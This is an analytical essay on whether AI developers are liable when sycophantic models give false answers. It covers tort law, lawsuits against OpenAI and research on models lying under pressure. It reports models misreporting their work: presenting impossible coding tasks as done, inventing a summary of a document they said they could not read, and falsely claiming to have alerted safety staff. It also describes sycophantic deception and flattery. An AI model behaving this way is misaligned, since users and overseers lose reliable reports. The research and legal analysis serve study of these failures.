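| Belief shifts with the conversation | It answers "unsafe" at first, but once the user has expressed her hope, every test in that conversation gives "safe" | The model may have been sincere at that moment, but had no stable belief |

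An overridden belief would not by itself make the developer liable for deceit, which depends on what its own staff knew or intended.

In variant B of the invented case, the engineers got the same wrong answer to neutral questions, so the model's belief had changed. A real developer might find that the model had only learned to agree. Ratings cover thousands of subjects, and a model can earn the reward for agreement in all of them by learning that one habit, without acquiring a separate false belief about each subject. False beliefs would earn extra reward only if the developer also rewarded honesty, as in strategic delusion.

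Sharma and colleagues found an early sign that a model can agree with a user's mistake without believing it. They chose 15 famous poems that each assistant could attribute correctly when asked directly, then asked for an analysis of each poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants frequently repeated the wrong name.

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) calls an answer strictly sycophantic only if the model agrees with a false claim despite knowing better. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only questions that a model still answered correctly after the options were swapped, then counted how many answers a user's wrong opinion could flip. If sycophancy means this, it is a poor example of sincere error, because the model had the knowledge to avoid every sycophantic falsehood. But these studies excluded questions the model could not answer, so their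 results don't show how often a model agrees because it doesn't know better.

*Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) also covers that case. Models could answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain", and the researchers counted changes from uncertain to wrong separately from changes from right to wrong. A model that is uncertain about a rare pair of medicines and then adopts the user's guess has stated a guess as fact, not overridden a belief. Stating a guess as fact does not support the honest-error defence either.

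### Claims that stop following beliefs

The most direct evidence about what feedback does to belief comes from Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*. They take the title word from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. To measure that indifference, they compare a model's belief $p$, the probability it gives to a statement, with its claim $y$, which is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. Their Bullshit Index is

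$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r_{pb}|, \qquad r_{pb} = \frac{\mu_{p,y=1} - \mu_{p,y=0}}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_{p,y=1}$ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, $\mu_{p,y=0}$ is its average belief in those it claims are false, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and $q$ is the share of statements it claims are true. The index is 0 when the model's claims follow its beliefs perfectly or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would, and 1 when its claims and beliefs are unrelated.

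For example, suppose the health assistant gives four pairs of medicines a 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 chance of being safe. If it calls the first two safe and the others unsafe, the index is 0. If feedback leads it to call the third pair safe as well without changing its beliefs, the index rises to about 0.42. If its belief about the third pair also rises to 0.9, the index returns to 0, because the model is now sincerely wrong. A developer who pleads honest error would therefore want a low index.

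Liang and colleagues calculated the index for simulated shopping. A customer could see only the prices of three products and asked an assistant which of them had some feature. In 3,600 scenarios, the researchers told the assistant in its prompt that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked it, or neither. They tested two small Llama models before and after training on feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. They used another language model to classify the assistant's claims and a multiple-choice question to measure the assistant's beliefs. For Llama-3-8b, the share of answers claiming that the cheapest product had the feature changed as follows.

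| What the prompt revealed | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. The researchers concluded that the model had become more "uncommitted to reporting" the truth than confused about it. The training also worked as intended, with more than 80 per cent of answers now receiving the top satisfaction rating.

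Both kinds of false claim weaken the honest-error defence. The model usually contradicted the prompt when the prompt showed that the feature was missing. If the prompt didn't indicate either way, the model was at best stating a guess as fact.

Feedback also made the assistant's answers emptier. One customer wanted a television with an OLED screen, but the assistant had no information about the screen type of two of the three sets. Before the feedback, it told the customer so. Afterwards, it suggested that those two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. Liang and colleagues class this as empty rhetoric, which rose by 39.8 per cent across the shopping scenarios but did not make customers' purchases noticeably worse. Statements that were literally true but misleading did more damage. In an example from another of their tests, an assistant mentions an investment fund's strong past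 returns but leaves out its high risks. In the shopping scenarios, such statements rose by 57.8 per cent and nearly doubled in harmfulness, measured by how much worse customers' purchases were. A developer could not defend such a statement as an honest error, because the model made no error.

The experiment has limits as evidence about medicine. The assistant in the experiment read the relevant fact in its prompt, whereas the health assistant would have had to learn about the drug interaction in training. The index also describes a set of statements, so a high value cannot prove that a model disbelieved one particular answer. Liang and colleagues reported scores close to 1 for two larger models, GPT-4o-mini (0.952) and GPT-4o (0.987), but those scores are harder to interpret because they come only from scenarios in which the prompt contained bad news. A model that read those prompts correctly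 would have similar beliefs throughout, and a correlation is hard to detect when one quantity barely varies. The correlations printed beside the scores are also ten times too large to fit the formula, probably because of a misplaced decimal point.

### Neutral answers and answers under pressure

Larger models also contradict their own beliefs. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 examples in which honesty conflicts with another goal, and tested 30 widely used models on them. They also asked each model about the same fact three times in neutral wording, and added two indirect questions if the fact had a yes-or-no answer. If the neutral answers were inconsistent, they recorded no belief and did not count the model's answer under pressure as a lie. If the neutral answers were consistent, they counted the answer under pressure as a lie when it was definite and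 contradicted them.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Grok 2 in 63 per cent. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but were not more honest. Their neutral answers were more consistent, though, which makes it more reasonable to ascribe beliefs to them.

Comparing a model's neutral and pressured answers can't alone show whether the pressure changed its belief or only made it say something else. Ren and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, wording the question in a way meant to remove the pressure, for instance by taking the model out of the role it had been playing. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6 per cent of cases, which suggests that it could still tell its lies from its honest answers. Language models' confessions can be unreliable, since Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted mistakes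 on 98 per cent of questions when Sharma and colleagues challenged its answers. But the 83.6 per cent covers honest answers as well as lies, so a model that confessed to everything would have got the honest ones wrong.

MASK does not specifically test sycophancy. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure it uses, which include requests for disinformation and half-finished drafts that already contain falsehoods. None is defined as a user with a mistaken opinion. Ren and colleagues also did not compare models before and after preference feedback, so their results can't show that feedback caused the lies.

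Their models are old now, but newer ones behave similarly in at least one field. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-DeceptionBench*, gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, software tasks that nobody could complete as specified, such as proving from a few tests that a program has no defects. They counted an answer as deceptive only if the model recognised the problem and still presented the goal as achievable. If the model missed the problem, they recorded a hallucination or a lack of ability. Even without rewards or threats in the prompt, 49.88 per cent of answers were deceptive. A developer's lawyers would need to draw the same distinction about a health assistant's answer before they pleaded honest error.

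### Where in the network agreement arises

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it favours at each one. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) did this for models given a user's incorrect opinion. The models at first preferred the correct answer. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the preference began to move towards the user's answer at around layer 19, and the opinion's effect on the model's internal activity peaked at around layer 23.

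This resembles an overridden belief, because the model favours the correct answer until a late stage and then switches away from it. But the researchers found that the late layers also represented the question differently, so more had changed than the choice of words. A developer could argue that the model's belief had changed by the time it answered, and that a preference halfway through the network is an unfinished calculation that shouldn't count as a belief.

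*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studies models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers could use a model's internal activity at the end of each sentence to predict how strongly it leaned towards the correct answer or the user's wrong one. They thought the models were probably actively suppressing the correct answer, but they did not demonstrate this, and a gradual lean towards the user could equally be a shift in belief. They also detected sycophantic reasoning much less accurately in Falcon, one of the four models, than in the Llama model.

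A better test of the health assistant would be to apply a truth probe while the model is reassuring the hopeful user. If the probe classified "these two medicines are safe together" as false, the developer would struggle to claim that the model was sincere.

### Beliefs that follow the user

A model should sometimes change its belief during a conversation, because what a user writes can be evidence. Suppose the assistant puts the chance that the medicines are safe together at 20 per cent, and the user mentions a friend who takes both without trouble. If such a remark is one and a half times as likely when the combination is safe as when it is not, then by Bayes' rule the estimate should rise to about 27 per cent. An assistant that jumped to 80 per cent would have given the remark far too much weight. The user's hope that the medicines are safe is not evidence, so it should not change the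 estimate.

Models seem to give users' opinions too much weight. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites work by Atwell and colleagues, who measured sycophancy as a departure from Bayes' rule and found that models move too far towards what the user believes. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports that repeated pressure has more effect than a single remark.

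Information about the user can be enough to make a model agree when it shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a message that invited agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models they tested, by an average of 7 percentage points, ranging from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. They measured only the models' answers, so they couldn't tell whether the models' beliefs had changed or the models had answered against them.

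In a case of sycophancy, the developer's best chance of an honest-error defence is to show that the user's pressure changed what the model believed. Deceit depends on what a speaker believed when he made the statement, so an adviser whose client has talked him into a mistake is sincere for as long as he believes it. The developer could argue that its model was in the same position. But the usual test of a model's sincerity, asking it the question neutrally, would count against the developer because the model would answer correctly. The developer would need to recreate the user's conversation and show that, at that point, the model also used the false belief in other tasks, such as planning her doses. Even if it succeeded, it would have proved that its health assistant's beliefs about drug safety depended on what patients hoped to hear, which would make a negligence claim harder to defend.

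### Reasons to doubt that the belief survives

The evidence for overridden beliefs has gaps. The before-and-after comparison by Liang and colleagues used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and the studies of internal activity also used small open models. Multiple-choice questions may also measure belief poorly, because the answer is itself an output. Feedback on conversations might leave that answer unchanged even if the model now relied on the falsehood in other tasks.

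Preference feedback could also change a belief if enough of it concerned the same fact. Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a false belief. A general chatbot's raters would hardly ever see two particular medicines together, but an assistant for patients with one disease might train on thousands of rated conversations about the same few drugs. If the raters kept rewarding the same false reassurance, the model might come to believe it, as in variant B. This is a guess, because Slocum and colleagues trained their models on documents rather than ratings.

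A more basic objection is that models may have no beliefs to preserve or change. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that language models have no beliefs or intentions, and that preference feedback makes them structurally indifferent to truth because it rewards answers for seeming reliable. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and avoid it by defining a belief as an answer the model gives consistently when not under pressure. DeVilling goes too far when he claims that the reward takes no account of truth, since Sharma and colleagues found that raters favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. But if he is right about beliefs, the honest-error defence fails for every AI system, because a model that believes nothing cannot be honestly mistaken.

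Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* warns that people who attribute agency to a program may shift blame away from its programmers and users. When the honest-error defence focuses on the model's sincerity rather than on the people who chose the raters and trained the model, it encourages a court to shift blame in this way.

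## When a developer owes a duty of care over what a model says

A claimant who cannot prove deceit does not automatically have a claim in negligence, because nobody owes a general duty to speak carefully. People give each other wrong directions and bad investment tips every day, and the law mostly leaves those who rely on them to bear the loss. In *Hedley Byrne*, Lord Reid explained why judges treat careless words more leniently than careless acts. Even careful people give firm opinions on social occasions without the checks they would make at work. A badly made product also usually causes only one accident, while a careless sentence can reach any number of people the speaker never had in mind. This second concern applies especially to a language model, since one false belief can affect everyone who asks the relevant question.

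Courts are much readier to find a duty when the words lead to physical injury than when they only cost someone money.

### Words that cause physical injury

In England, the woman who took the two medicines would rely on the ordinary duty to take care not to cause foreseeable injury, which can extend to words. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), an inspector certified a home-built light aircraft as fit to fly, and it crashed and injured a passenger. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care, whether or not the passenger had relied on the certificate. The woman has a stronger case than the passenger because she asked the health assistant the question herself and acted on its answer.

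American law starts from a similar place in section 311 of the Restatement, which covers careless information that leads to physical harm. Its commentary gives particular weight to speakers whose business is to supply information on which people's safety depends. California's Civil Code goes further by making everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, so a court there needs a reason to excuse a defendant from the duty. A company that markets a health assistant knows that people will take medicines because of what the assistant tells them. The company probably owes them a duty in both countries, and the duty is the same in all four variants, including variant D, where there was no breach.

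An American developer would respond by citing *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to help them gather wild mushrooms. They relied on its descriptions, ate what they picked and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. Putnam had bought copies from a British publisher and distributed them in the United States, but had not written or edited the book.

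The federal appeals court for the western states rejected every claim. It held that strict product liability covers tangible things, not the ideas in a book. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges distinguished those cases by comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might be a product if it failed to yield the result it was designed for. They rejected the negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate unless it takes on that task. Putnam also had no duty to warn readers that it had not checked the guide's accuracy.

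So physical injury does not guarantee a duty, at least for publishers. The decision doesn't bind California's state courts, where most of the suits against OpenAI are pending, but defendants can cite it as persuasive authority.

### Publisher, adviser or manufacturer

Putnam won because it had only passed on other people's words, whereas a developer chooses the training data, decides which answers to reward and sells a system that composes a new reply to each question. The comparison with a publisher is strongest in variant A, if the assistant reproduced an entry from the old drug reference. It is weak in variant B, where the false reassurance came from the developer's own feedback rather than from an outside author.

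To the user, the assistant looks more like an adviser, because she described her situation and received an answer meant for her. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* reports that the complaint over Sam Nelson's death alleges ChatGPT was "presenting itself as an expert in dosing and interactions". If a court accepted the comparison to an adviser, it could find a duty even for financial loss. But a pharmacist knows that a particular customer is asking, while nobody at the developer knew this conversation was taking place.

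That feature makes the developer resemble a manufacturer, which also sells to strangers and is absent when accidents happen. A manufacturer owes a duty to anyone its product might foreseeably injure, even without a special relationship. But the duty seldom covers purely financial loss, and a court might hold that a model's answer is not a product because it consists of words.

I think a developer should be treated like a manufacturer when its assistant's answer leads to physical injury, because the developer's carelessness lies in how it built and tested the assistant. A claimant who lost only money would usually have to show that the developer was acting as an adviser.

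### A missed tax deadline

Suppose a self-employed plumber asks the same company's general chatbot when his tax return is due. It gives him a date two months too late, and he has to pay £900 in penalties and interest (the figures are invented). He has suffered no physical injury or property damage.

In England he would need to show the special relationship that *Hedley Byrne* requires. The House of Lords explained this requirement in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), where investors had bought a company's shares in reliance on its audited accounts. The auditors owed the investors no duty because they had done the audit for a different purpose. A duty normally arises only if the adviser knew who would receive the advice, what the recipient would use it for, and that the recipient was likely to act on it without checking elsewhere.

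The plumber easily satisfies part of this, because he asked the question himself and made his purpose plain. But only the software received his question, so a court would have to decide whether the company knew of it, as the court in *Quoine* had to decide what a programmer knew about trades he never saw. If the company advertised help with tax returns, it had at least considered this type of question. With a general chatbot, a court might also think it unreasonable for him to rely on the answer when the tax authority publishes the date.

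Section 552 of the Restatement limits American claims in a similar way. A person who supplies information is liable only to those he meant to guide, or to a limited group he knew would receive it, and only for losses in the transaction he meant to influence or one much like it. Filing a tax return may not be the kind of business transaction the section covers.

Two New York decisions by Judge Cardozo illustrate the limit. In *Glanzer v. Shepard* (1922), public weighers overstated the weight of 905 bags of beans and had to compensate the buyer, who had received their certificate and paid based on it. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly certified a company's balance sheet, but a lender who relied on it could not recover for negligence. Cardozo feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

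The answer the plumber received resembles the weighers' certificate, because the chatbot produced it for one person making one decision. But the model's answers as a whole look more like the balance sheet. If the model gave 100,000 people the same wrong date and each lost £900, the developer would owe £90 million for one error. A court worried about this could restrict the duty to products sold for tax advice.

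### The airline chatbot

A claimant did recover a purely financial loss in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

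Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

The tribunal then found negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because he was its customer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, since he had no reason to trust one part of the website over another. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. It did not ask what the chatbot had believed, and it did not need information about how the system worked, which Air Canada had not provided.

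The plumber could make only limited use of this decision, which binds no other court. Air Canada was the deployer, and its chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to its own customer. A developer doesn't have the special knowledge of tax deadlines that an airline has of its fares.

### A legal duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose a wider duty to address what they call "careless speech", meaning plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. They argue that these errors, though each may be too small for anyone to sue over, gradually damage science, education and the shared knowledge that democracies depend on. A sincere model can produce careless speech, because it does not require an intention to deceive.

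"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) examines European human rights law and EU legislation on AI, online platforms and product liability, and finds only limited duties of truth in particular sectors. It therefore proposes a new duty for language model providers, modelled partly on the obligations of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries. Providers would have to bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes.

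One of their precedents is a German case about Google's autocomplete, which had linked a businessman's name with "fraud" and "Scientology". Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that Google could be liable for the suggestions its software produced. But the court required Google to act only once it knew of a violation, not to check every suggestion in advance. The case supports a duty to correct known errors better than it supports a general duty of truth. The wider proposal is also mainly a matter for regulators, since tort law compensates particular people for particular losses.

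Any duty of care over what a model says, whether it comes from a court or a legislature, faces objections based on free speech, immunity for online intermediaries and disclaimers.

The judges in the mushroom case worried that publishers who had to check every fact would publish less. Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, made a broader free-speech argument in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the First Amendment bars "attempted regulation via tort law". In 2025 Judge Conway refused to dismiss the case on that ground. Transparency Coalition's *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* explains that her decision did not settle whether the chatbot's output was protected. A more general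 reply to the free-speech argument is that doctors are already liable for careless advice, even though advice is speech. The US Supreme Court acknowledged in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) that malpractice law is a traditional form of regulation. The strength of this reply depends on how closely a developer resembles an adviser.

A developer could object that it is immune under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act because its model only recombines what others wrote. Section 230 prevents American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. But it does not cover content that the service helped to create, and a language model composes its own sentences. Justice Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated content might fall outside the section for this reason. The immunity argument is strongest where an assistant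 quotes a source word for word, and it would not help the developer in variant B.

A disclaimer can prevent a duty from arising at all, as Heller's did in *Hedley Byrne*. Under OpenAI's terms of use, users rely on its output at their "sole risk" and must not treat it as a substitute for professional advice. Courts don't always give effect to such terms. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a surveyor had valued a modest house for a lender and missed an unsupported chimney, which later collapsed. The House of Lords held that he owed the buyer a duty, and that it would be unreasonable to let him rely on his disclaimer. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital's requirement that patients give up claims for negligence. A disclaimer is also less convincing if the product keeps inviting the reliance that the terms forbid. It would be a bigger obstacle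 for the plumber than for the injured user, because the plumber could have checked the date in a minute.

### The suits against OpenAI

Pending suits in the United States will test these arguments. Allan Brooks, who ran a recruiting business in Ontario, asked ChatGPT in May 2025 to explain the number pi. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc*, an amended complaint dated November 2025, the chatbot assured him over the following weeks that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory that could break industry-standard encryption. It allegedly reassured him each of the more than 50 times he asked for a reality check. He spent over 300 hours on the product in 21 days and contacted the National Security Agency and the Canadian police. He began to doubt the discovery when Google's Gemini told him the chance that it was real was close to zero.

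Brooks brings five claims: strict liability for defective design and for failure to warn, negligence on the same two grounds, and unfair competition. The complaint alleges that OpenAI owed a duty of reasonable care to "all foreseeable users", but it doesn't plead negligent misrepresentation. By treating OpenAI as a manufacturer, Brooks avoids having to prove a special relationship, but he may still struggle to recover for the financial, reputational and emotional harm he alleges. The California Supreme Court held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that businesses near a gas leak could not recover purely financial losses in negligence, and the state's courts also restrict claims for emotional distress alone.

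None of the complaint's five claims requires proof that ChatGPT disbelieved what it said. Knowledge matters for the warnings and for punitive damages, but there the complaint refers to what OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, knew. The complaint does allege that Brooks did not know ChatGPT would "deliberately lie and manipulate him", and that ChatGPT lied when it told him it had sent their conversation to OpenAI's safety staff. OpenAI later confirmed that users cannot trigger human review in this way.

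Brooks's complaint quotes ChatGPT offering something close to an honest-error defence. When he confronted it, it replied that it had reinforced the story because it "saw logic, pattern, and structure", and that its training was "to help construct, not to deceive". Such confessions are unreliable, but even if this one were accurate, it would not defeat any of the five claims. A duty of care may be easiest to justify for the false promise of a safety review, because that promise concerned OpenAI's own procedures, just as Air Canada's chatbot had described the airline's own fares.

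The suit Scott Winters filed in July 2026 over ChatGPT's medical advice is closer to the health assistant. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT told him his dizzy spells were not yet serious and encouraged him to keep resting in a recliner. When he mentioned tenderness in his groin on the morning of 13 July 2025, it allegedly replied that this was "not something dangerous". Hours later he had a massive pulmonary embolism, which his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals.

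Winters alleges that ChatGPT gave him fewer disclaimers the longer he used it. In October 2024, when he asked about numbness in his thigh, it told him to consult a healthcare provider. By February 2025, according to the complaint, it was interpreting a prostate test without that advice and offering to help with a treatment plan. If he proves this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that he should have remembered a warning in the terms of use.

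The table shows what each claimant alleges. Michael Lines, another ChatGPT user, has bipolar disorder. His claims come from Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, Winters's from Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*, and those of Nelson's parents from Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*.

| Claimant | What ChatGPT allegedly told the user | Alleged harm | Main claims |
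|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | His mathematical discovery was real | Financial, reputational and emotional | Strict liability, negligence, unfair competition |
| Winters | His symptoms were not dangerous | Pulmonary embolism; loss of career and home | Negligence, strict liability, invasion of privacy, unfair competition |
| Nelson's parents | Xanax would relieve nausea from kratom | Death | Strict liability, negligence, wrongful death, unfair business practices, unlicensed practice of medicine |
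| Lines | His belief that he was Jesus might be a divine calling | Suicide attempt | Strict liability, negligence, unfair competition, negligent undertaking |

None of these claims has the model's belief as an element. Lines adds a claim of negligent undertaking, which applies to someone who takes on a protective task and performs it carelessly. This could help a claimant avoid the outcome of the mushroom case, because the court there accepted that a publisher might assume a duty to check. Winters similarly alleges that OpenAI told the public that ChatGPT had safeguards to identify users in a medical crisis. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, he also claims negligence per se, in which the breach of a statute, here the licensing rules for medicine, replaces proof of carelessness.

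State governments have mostly avoided the question of duty by relying on consumer law. In December 2025 dozens of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and twelve other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", asking for safety tests before release and independent audits. The letter came too late to show what OpenAI could have foreseen when Brooks and Winters were using ChatGPT, but later claimants can cite it. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) describes the central allegation as marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks. Texas then sued under its deceptive trade practices law. *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and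 CEO Sam Altman* (The Post Newspaper, 2026) reports the state's complaint that models can produce inaccurate information without users learning of the risk. These suits allege that OpenAI deceived people about its product, so the model's sincerity about medicine or mathematics would not rebut the allegation.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI owes its users a duty of care over false answers. In February a San Francisco judge coordinated twelve suits, including Brooks's, in California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), and Winters's later joined them. Coordination only determines who manages the cases. In April a court rejected OpenAI's argument that a parallel state case should end a federal suit over a murder-suicide, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

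In *Garcia*, Judge Conway went further and treated Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, and not from the ideas or expressions within it. She was ruling on the pleadings, and the case settled before she reached the merits, so Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* regards whether a chatbot is a product as an open question. Her distinction between defects and expression is hard to apply to the health assistant, because the alleged defect is that it gives false answers.

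OpenAI disputes both points in Florida, where victims' families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing it. It argued in September that it had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*) and in October that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In late November it was still seeking dismissal of the amended suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). It argues in part that there is no liability when a criminal misuses factual information from a chatbot. A ruling on that ground would not settle what OpenAI owes a patient who receives a false answer.

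## Which training choices fall short of reasonable care

Once a court accepts that the developer owed the injured user a duty of care, the user has to prove that the developer breached it. She has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and this one did not, such as buying the current drug reference or testing the assistant on known drug interactions. A false answer alone is not enough, because reasonable care does not prevent every error.

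### The cost of a check and the injuries it would prevent

Judge Learned Hand reduced this question to a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo. The man employed to look after the barge had been ashore since the day before. Hand thought the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours. He explained that the duty depended on the probability $P$ that the barge would break away, the loss $L$ if it did, and the burden $B$ of taking precautions. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

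$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a check costing $400,000 a year would prevent 10,000 of the health assistant's wrong answers annually, and each injury costs $30,000 (all the numbers are invented). Most wrong answers hurt nobody, because the user asks a pharmacist or never takes the medicine. If one wrong answer in 5,000 injures someone, the check prevents two injuries a year, which would have cost $60,000, so the developer is not careless to omit it. If one in 200 does, the check prevents 50 injuries, which would have cost $1.5 million, and omitting it is careless. The check costs as much as the injuries it prevents when one wrong answer in 750 injures someone.

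The formula has no term for what the model believed, but a sincere falsehood affects the terms it does have. A model with a stable false belief gives the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, so it endangers more people than a model that occasionally guesses wrong. The developer's own testers get that answer too, so the error is easier to find. Both effects make it harder to excuse a developer who didn't check for the error.

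The calculation depends on numbers a developer may not have. Injured users seldom report back, so a developer could honestly be unsure whether the injury rate is one in 5,000 or one in 200. A court would ask what a reasonable developer would have estimated at the time. A developer that never tried to estimate the rate would be in a weak position, because a small study of what users do with wrong answers is itself a precaution and would probably be cheap.

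The formula also treats a dollar saved by the developer as equal to a dollar's worth of injury to a stranger. English judges have been more reluctant to do that. In *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), Lord Reid said that a reasonable person would neglect even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of removing it. American judges usually instruct jurors on the reasonable person rather than the formula, and jurors may be unimpressed by a company that priced its users' injuries and chose to save money rather than prevent them.

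A check can also harm users. In the screen that Alber and colleagues built for medical claims, about one alarm in five was false. If a screen like that blocked a correct warning from the assistant, someone might be injured because of the precaution, and that injury belongs in $B$. In England, the Compensation Act 2006 lets a court consider whether requiring a precaution would discourage a desirable activity, and answering health questions for people who can't easily see a doctor might well be one.

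### Walters v. OpenAI

The most useful precedent for a developer is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia trial court decided on 19 May 2025. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb, Frederick Riehl, a journalist at the gun news site AmmoLand.com, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington State's attorney general. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then gave it a link to the whole document. ChatGPT replied that it had no access to the internet, but after he tried several more times it produced a summary anyway. The summary said that the suit accused the foundation's treasurer of embezzlement and that the treasurer was Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host. ChatGPT had invented both claims, and Riehl established within an hour and a half that they were false. Walters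 sued OpenAI for defamation.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had suffered no damage, as he admitted under questioning.

On fault, the judge found first that Walters had not proved his case. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes her statement that he had identified no evidence of the procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used, or of any failure to follow them. Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, adds that Walters offered no deposition testimony, documents or expert report on the point. The judge also found that OpenAI had taken care. Its expert, Dr White, testified that the company had gone to great lengths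 to reduce such errors and called its efforts "industry-leading", and Walters did not try to rebut this evidence. The judge counted OpenAI's many warnings about inaccurate output in its favour as well.

The positive finding is weaker than it sounds because the court heard only one expert, and courts usually accept what a sole expert says. If a second expert had testified, the judge might have had to send the question to a jury.

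Walters mainly argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it made things up. The judge answered that this would make a developer liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took", which is strict liability, not negligence. She was right. Every developer knows that its model will make some errors, and a model fresh from pretraining is bound to make some about rare facts, so the argument would make careful and careless developers alike liable. Walters showed the court a risk but no precaution whose burden it could weigh under Hand's formula. The judge's objection does not apply to a claimant who can name the check the developer omitted.

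An honest-error defence would have added nothing to OpenAI's case. Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, and the judge looked for it among OpenAI's staff. She found no evidence that anyone there "had any way of knowing" that the output would probably be false, according to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. ChatGPT's state of mind would also have been an awkward subject for OpenAI, because the model had just told Riehl that it could not read the document it then summarised. Its summary therefore looks much more like a guess stated as fact than a sincere falsehood.

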